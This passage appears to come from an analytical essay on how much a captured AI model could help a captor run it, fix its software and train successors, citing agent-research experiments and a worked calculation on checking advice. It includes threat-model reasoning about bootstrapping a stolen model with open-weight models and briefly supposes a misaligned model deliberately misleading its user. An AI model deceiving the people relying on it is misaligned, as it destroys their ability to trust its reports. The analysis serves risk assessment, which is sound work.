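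The engineering had gone well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents lacked judgement about the research. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both spent less than half of their model budget. A copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never accepted one. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

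Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. The result dates from mid-2026 and may not last, since stronger models have appeared since then.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this claim on its own measurements. By March 2028, it hopes to have an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision. Anthropic classified its own research and likewise found none that ran without people.

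A captor would get the most help with running and adapting a model, because he can usually state the goal and measure the result. To train a successor, someone has to decide which experiments are worth running on the available chips and when an approach has failed. Current models are weakest at those decisions, which are also where a captor without experienced researchers would most need help.

### The starting problem

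A model can give this help only if it already works, so a captor who can't get the captured model to run can't ask it why. Kirgis and colleagues encountered a small version of this problem when their agents overcame every technical obstacle except a fault in the scaffold that ran them, which the researchers had to repair by hand.

The captor could begin with a weaker model. Open-weight models already run on ordinary hardware, and the best of them can answer many questions about the standard software for running other models. One of them might help him get the captured model partly working, and he could then use the captured model to look for the remaining faults. This should work best when the captured model has a familiar design. An older public model's training data would contain little about an architecture that an AI invented later, so the captor would have to do more of the early work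 himself.

Even a model that works properly misses many faults in the software around it. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past failures of its Claude service and found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of them in advance. A captured model might do better if it came with its makers' notes. But if a wrong setting had damaged its answers, it could misdiagnose that setting too.

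The captor also has to recognise bad advice. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the model's advice is right 90 per cent of the time at each, and any error ruins the job. If he follows the advice blindly, he succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Now suppose he can test each piece of advice before using it, and asks again whenever it fails. If the test passes all good advice and one in ten bad pieces, the advice he accepts is right 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or 98.9 per cent, of the time, and he completes all 20 steps about 80 per cent of the time. The whole gain comes from the test. The calculation assumes that each new answer is independent of the last, which is optimistic, since a model often repeats its mistakes.

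Novices are poor at checking what a model tells them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83 per cent of the people with AI tried to verify the models' answers. Yet when they said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people without AI. A captor who acted on such confidence would often be wrong.

With software, a user can let a program do much of the testing, and a failed attempt usually has minor consequences. But the only conclusive test of a captured reactor or weapon may be to switch it on. He could ask an older model for a second opinion, but it might not understand the technology, or it might share the first model's mistaken belief. A misaligned model might also mislead him deliberately, and he is unlikely to notice if he can't catch its honest mistakes. He would do better to start with questions whose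 answers he can check on equipment he already understands, although a good record there would not prove that the model was right about machines that only it understood.
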